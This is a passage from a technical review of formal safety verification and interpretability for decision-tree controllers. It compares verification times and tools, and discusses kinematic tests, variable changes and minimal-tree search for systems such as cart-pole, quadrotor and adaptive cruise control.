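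The quadrotor is the most demanding case, with six variables and a much larger tree. Starting anywhere in a small square, it stays inside its corridor for all 30 control periods and ends in the goal region. Ivanov and colleagues had earlier verified the neural network that this tree imitates. Schilling and colleagues report that Ivanov's group had to divide the starting set into 16 parts to limit the error, and that each part took between 10 and 59 minutes, which makes at least 160 minutes of computing in total. Verifying the tree required no division and took at most 6.5 minutes. The two groups used different software, so the times are only roughly comparable. The tree also imitates the network imperfectly, so the proof for the tree does not apply to the network and is useful only if the tree controls the drone.

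The authors also tested whether a general tool could do the same job. A tree-controlled system is a special case of a hybrid automaton, a standard model for hybrid systems, so they translated their systems into this form and ran JuliaReach on them. For cart-pole, it handled the first four periods in 22 seconds and got stuck in the fifth, when it first had to cut a set. It failed on the other systems in the same way. A general tool does not exploit the facts that switches happen only at fixed times and that a set which passes a test whole can skip the other branch, so it has to examine every possible switch. JuliaReach was the only general tool they tried. Misuse is unlikely to explain the failure, since their own program builds on the same software and Schilling helped to develop JuliaReach, but another tool might do better.

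### Limits and later work

Most of the trees are tiny, and the authors admit that the control tasks are relatively simple. In their experience, the size of a tree matters less than how often the reachable set straddles a test and has to be split. They tried and failed to verify a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts hanging down and the cart has to swing it up. The fixpoint check does not work for systems whose equations change over time.

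They planned to reduce the error from cutting by replacing the boxes with sets that a program can cut exactly. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) introduces a representation meant to describe exactly the reachable sets of nonlinear systems with switches, though not specifically for trees. Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, three of the four authors, have since worked on a different problem, how to search for small trees directly (*In Search of Trees*).

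The closest successor is the work of König and colleagues, which also pushes sets through a tree and cuts them at its tests, but adds a way to improve a tree that fails. When a set leaves the safe region, the program traces it back to the states where the problem began and trains the tree further from those states. On a version of the mountain car, none of the original trees was safe from every starting position. After at most five rounds of training, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal from the entire starting range. The 2023 proof covered about 30% of that range. Much of the improvement came from extra training alone, since 46 of 60 runs also succeeded when training did not use the traced-back states.

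Their cart-pole results are less complete. The average number of steps they could prove safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no tree reached the target of 200 because the program ran out of memory. This is weaker than a proof for unlimited time, but their trees are deeper, with up to seven tests on a path instead of two, and the requirement includes the cart's position. Their method also works in discrete time, so it does not check what happens between decisions. Checking this was the main advance of the 2023 paper.

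Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) check the motion between decisions in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their controllers are Boolean circuits that divide the states into boxes with one action each. The verification follows much the same scheme of enclosing, cutting and repeating, with a fixpoint check. When verification fails, the program goes back one decision at a time until it finds a different action from which the system can stay safe, then changes the circuit only in the affected boxes. They prove that this procedure always ends, though not always with a repair, and they used it to repair unsafe controllers in three benchmarks. The leaves of a decision tree are also boxes with one action each, so the same repair should in principle work for trees.

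## Whether small trees make a controller understandable

Ashok and colleagues called their trees "more understandable" and claimed that engineers can maintain, modify and debug them more easily. Schilling and colleagues presented decision trees as interpretable substitutes for neural networks. The two groups counted nodes and measured how well the controllers performed or how long verification took, but neither tested whether anyone understood the trees.

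Ashok and colleagues relied on a textbook and earlier papers for the claim that decision trees are understandable. Their only added argument was that a test such as "distance is at most 30" is easier to read than the single-bit tests in a binary decision diagram. That is plausible, but a tree could be easier to read than a diagram of bits or a table with six million rows and still be hard to understand. They left a detailed study of readability in hybrid systems to future work.

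### Reading three trees

Calling a controller explainable can mean that an engineer can follow a single decision, understand the whole rule, or see why the rule is safe. A tree may allow one of these without the others.

The five-node cart-pole tree is easy to follow. The controller pushes left if the pole leans or falls left beyond a small threshold, and otherwise pushes right. It is much harder to see why this is safe. Suppose the pole leans left by 0.01 radians and is falling left at 0.17 radians per second. Neither value reaches its threshold, so the controller pushes right, which makes the pole fall left about twice as fast. The controller corrects this only at its next decision. Knowing the rule is not enough to tell that the pole will stay upright, and Schilling and colleagues had to prove it by computing the reachable states.

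The quadrotor's tree has 177 nodes, and Schilling and colleagues considered it too large to depict. It has 89 leaves, so some decisions take at least seven tests, which an engineer can still follow on paper. But the leaves divide a six-dimensional space into 89 boxes, about eleven for each of the eight actions, and few people could keep all of them in mind.

In the cruise-control tree with 2,713 nodes, some decisions take at least eleven tests. Written out as if-statements at 50 lines a page, the tree would fill more than 50 pages. An engineer has reason to trust the tree because it inherits the safety of the proven strategy, but that does not explain why Ego has to brake at a particular gap.

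### Tests that mean something

Ashok and colleagues pruned the cruise-control tree to as few as 877 nodes, but the car it controlled then fell far behind the one in front. They also wrote a tree by hand with only 25 nodes, using different tests based on the equations of motion for the two cars.

Their code asks what would happen if Front braked as hard as possible from now on. It lets Ego take an action for one second, assumes that Ego then brakes too, and calculates the smallest gap that results. While both accelerations stay constant, the gap after t seconds is

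d + (v_F − v_E)t + ½(a_F − a_E)t²,

where d is the current gap, v_F and v_E are the velocities of Front and Ego, and a_F and a_E are their accelerations. As an example, suppose that both cars drive at 10 metres per second, 40 metres apart. In the model, a car can brake until it is reversing at 10 metres per second, which takes Front ten seconds.

| Ego's action in the first second | Gap after 1 second | Gap after 10 seconds | Smallest gap |
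|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 38 m | 2 m | −2 m (crash) |
| Hold speed | 39 m | 21 m | 20 m |
| Brake | 40 m | 40 m | 40 m |

The controller accelerates if doing so would keep the smallest gap above 5 metres, holds its speed if that is safe but accelerating is not, and otherwise brakes. Here it holds its speed. An engineer can follow this decision, remember the whole rule, and see why it is safe: whatever Ego does now, it can still avoid a crash by braking from the next second on.

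The tree is more complex than its 25 nodes suggest, because each test can contain several lines of arithmetic. Ashok and colleagues describe the controller as safe and optimal, but they do not report its performance alongside that of the other trees. Still, the arithmetic is familiar to any engineer who works on cars, while a thousand thresholds chosen by a learning program are not.

Writing such a tree by hand takes expertise and time. Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, present a tool that does part of the work. Larsen is not an author, though three of his co-authors from 2019 are. The expert gives the tool a template for a test, such as

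d + (v_o − v_f) · c₀ > c₁,

where v_o and v_f are the velocities of the expert's own car and the car in front. The expert can limit a constant to a few values, for instance 0, 5 or 10 for c₁, and the tool tries them all. If a constant can be any number, the tool finds a good value by curve fitting.

To choose between the expert's tests and ordinary ones, the tool divides each test's score (by default, its entropy) by a priority between 0 and 1 and picks the test with the lowest result. A test with priority ½ is therefore chosen over one with priority 1 only if it separates the actions at least twice as well. The tool uses tests with priority 0 only when all others have failed, so an expert can supply a few meaningful tests and leave the tool to find the rest. The expert can also pick each test by hand, rebuild any part of a finished tree and watch a simulation of its decisions.

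The paper's main example is another version of the cruise controller, with different speed limits, so its node counts cannot be compared with those from 2019. A standard tree had 987 nodes, which Ashok and colleagues call "still too large to be explained". A tree with tests based on the equations of motion had 11 nodes and allowed exactly the same actions. Its root checks whether accelerating is safe, the next node checks whether holding speed is safe, and most of the others deal with the highest and lowest speeds.

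They report that this tree was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model, but do not say what it was. They also mention a similar experience in manufacturing, citing a private communication. These are anecdotes, but they are better evidence of understanding than a node count, because in the first case someone learned something from reading the tree.

The same paper has an example of a small tree that is safe and very easy to understand, but useless. When the tool could drop allowed actions, it shrank the controller to three nodes, and the car did nothing but slow down until it reached its minimum speed.

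Another way to get meaningful tests is to change the variables before computing the strategy. Brorholt and colleagues did this for the bouncing ball by replacing its height with its mechanical energy. For a ball of mass m at height p with velocity v, the energy is mgp + ½mv², where g is gravitational acceleration. This energy stays constant in free fall, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states fits a grid much better. They also changed the variables of two other systems. One was a satellite that must avoid obstacles while circling a central point, for which they used its angle and its distance from the centre. The distance changes only when the satellite steers inwards or outwards.

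| System | Grid cells, original | Grid cells, new variables | Tree nodes, original | Tree nodes, new variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 176,400 | 27,300 | 4,913 | 544 |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 940 | 49 |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 99 | 32 |

The shields in each pair are similar but not identical, because Brorholt and colleagues chose the grids by eye so that the plots looked alike. They wanted to reduce the computation needed to produce shields, and did not claim to make the shields easier to read.

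For cart-pole, they knew of no physical quantity that would help. They computed a rough shield with a lookahead of only three steps and fitted a curve through the middle of the region where both actions are allowed. They then replaced the angular velocity ω with its distance from that curve, ω + 141.6953θ³ + 4.5508θ. This cut the tree from 99 nodes to 32, but an engineer would probably rather read 99 nodes about angles and speeds than 32 about this expression. For the ball and the satellite, engineers already use the new variables, so those trees probably did become easier to understand as they shrank.

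### Deep trees and compact networks

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton questioned whether trees are more interpretable than neural networks, arguing that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. He also distinguished between working out one decision and reading the whole model. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues build on this distinction in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025). They criticise node counts as a measure of interpretability because a person working out a decision follows only one path and never looks at most of the nodes.

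Studies with people are expensive, so the researchers looked for substitutes that a computer can measure. They distilled neural networks into about 40,000 simpler policies for 16 control tasks and video games. These policies were trees, small networks, linear formulas and *oblique trees*, whose tests combine several variables. They rewrote policies as Python programs with every operation written out. They used the time a program takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

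Trees did better than networks on time. Networks could do better on size than trees with a similar number of parameters, which supports Lipton's point. When Kohler and colleagues also considered performance, a network offered the best compromise for landing a spacecraft, and a tree was best for playing Pong.

Neither measure accounts for what a test means. If someone swapped the names of speed and distance throughout a program, it would mislead readers, but its running time and size would hardly change. The kinematic tests for the car take more arithmetic than simple thresholds, so they might score worse on time per test, even though they make the rule clear.

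Kohler and colleagues support their measures by noting that the results agree with user studies, which found trees easier to understand than networks and formulas. However, the works they cite include a position paper and a paper on predicting protein function. Both are about classifiers, which label each example separately. A controller makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situation in which it makes the next. Kohler and colleagues note that a person might have to read a policy repeatedly during a task. They also cite surveys which argue that any belief about interpretability needs testing with particular users and a particular application.

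Defenders of trees can reply that each decision has a short explanation, even in a very large tree. If Ego brakes, an engineer can list the dozen or so tests that led to the leaf, all in metres and metres per second, and knows that Ego will do the same in every other state that gives the same results. In a network, most of the weights usually contribute to every decision, and a single weight rarely means anything. An engineer can also change one leaf of a tree without affecting the rest of the controller, or replace thresholds with better tests.

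This is a good reply when the aim is to investigate a single decision, for example after an accident. Lipton's objection still holds for someone who wants to understand all 2,713 nodes at once.

### Easy to verify, hard to read

Kohler and colleagues note that some researchers treat fast verification as a sign of interpretability. Tree ensembles are a counterexample. In a *tree ensemble*, every tree scores each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest total. Schubert and Höller's *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* gives an example with three trees and two actions. The trees score the first action 6, 5 and 1, and the second 1, 8 and 5. The controller takes the second action, by 14 to 12, although the first tree strongly favours the first. To explain the decision, an engineer has to follow a path through every tree and then compare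 the totals. With 30 trees, each up to 15 levels deep, this could mean hundreds of tests.

A computer handles this much better. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate neural networks. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. The verification method groups states that satisfy the same conditions, then uses a solver built for tree ensembles to check whether the policy can lead from one group to another. If no chain of groups leads from a start state to an unsafe one, the policy is safe.

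Schubert and Höller instead store whole sets of reachable states as binary decision diagrams. For a block-stacking task with 30 trees of up to 15 levels, one version of their method proved safety in 72 minutes, while the earlier method ran out of time or memory. So the controller was proved safe even though hardly anyone could read it. The seven-node acrobot tree is easy to read, but Schilling and colleagues could prove it successful only from a tiny set of starting states.

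### Searching for the smallest tree

Distillation produces a tree that works, but it does not show whether a much smaller tree would work as well. Demirović and colleagues answer this by searching through all trees up to a chosen size, starting with the smallest. They allow only a fixed list of thresholds for each variable, which makes the number of trees finite. Their program runs each tree in a simulator and keeps the one that reaches the goal fastest or, in a balancing task, keeps the system balanced longest. The simulator must have no randomness, but the program does not need equations for the system.

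There are up to |P|ⁿ · |A|ⁿ⁺¹ trees of a given shape with n tests, where |P| is the number of possible tests and |A| is the number of actions. The program therefore skips trees that would behave the same as one it has already run. Suppose a tree tests whether a variable is at least 1, and the lowest value that passed the test during the run was 2.3. Raising the threshold to 2 would not have changed any decision, so the program goes straight to 3. In an extended version of the paper, Demirović and colleagues sketch a proof that this skipping never discards a better tree. The program also stops a simulation as soon as the tree can no longer beat the best one so far.

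The table gives the results for trees with up to two levels of tests and 100 starting states.

| Task | Time without skipping | Time with skipping | Trees run without skipping | Trees run with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 7.5 s | 1.3 s | 2.2 million | 88,000 |
| Mountain car | 6.6 s | 0.4 s | 518,000 | 24,000 |
| Pendulum | 131.4 s | 23.9 s | 845,000 | 205,000 |

With three levels, the search took up to 24 minutes on average. More thresholds usually made it slower, but for cart-pole, going from 10 to 15 per variable cut the average from 24 minutes to 10 seconds. The extra thresholds made possible a tree that balanced the pole for all 10,000 steps, the most the simulation allowed, so the program could stop early.

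When the search finishes, no other tree within the chosen size and thresholds performs better from the given starting states than the one it returns, and no smaller one performs equally well. The search can also prove that no such tree solves the task. The guarantee covers performance in a finite number of simulations, not other starting states or what happens between the simulator's steps, so an engineer who needs a safety proof would still have to verify the tree afterwards.

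The running time grows exponentially with the number of tests. The experiments with a fixed limit allowed at most six tests, whereas the quadrotor's tree has 88. Demirović and colleagues acknowledge that some systems may have no small tree that can control them. They believe small trees are valuable for interpretability, but they did not test this with readers either. Their program compares only single variables with constants, so it could not find the kinematic rule for the car unless someone first added the worst-case gap as a variable.
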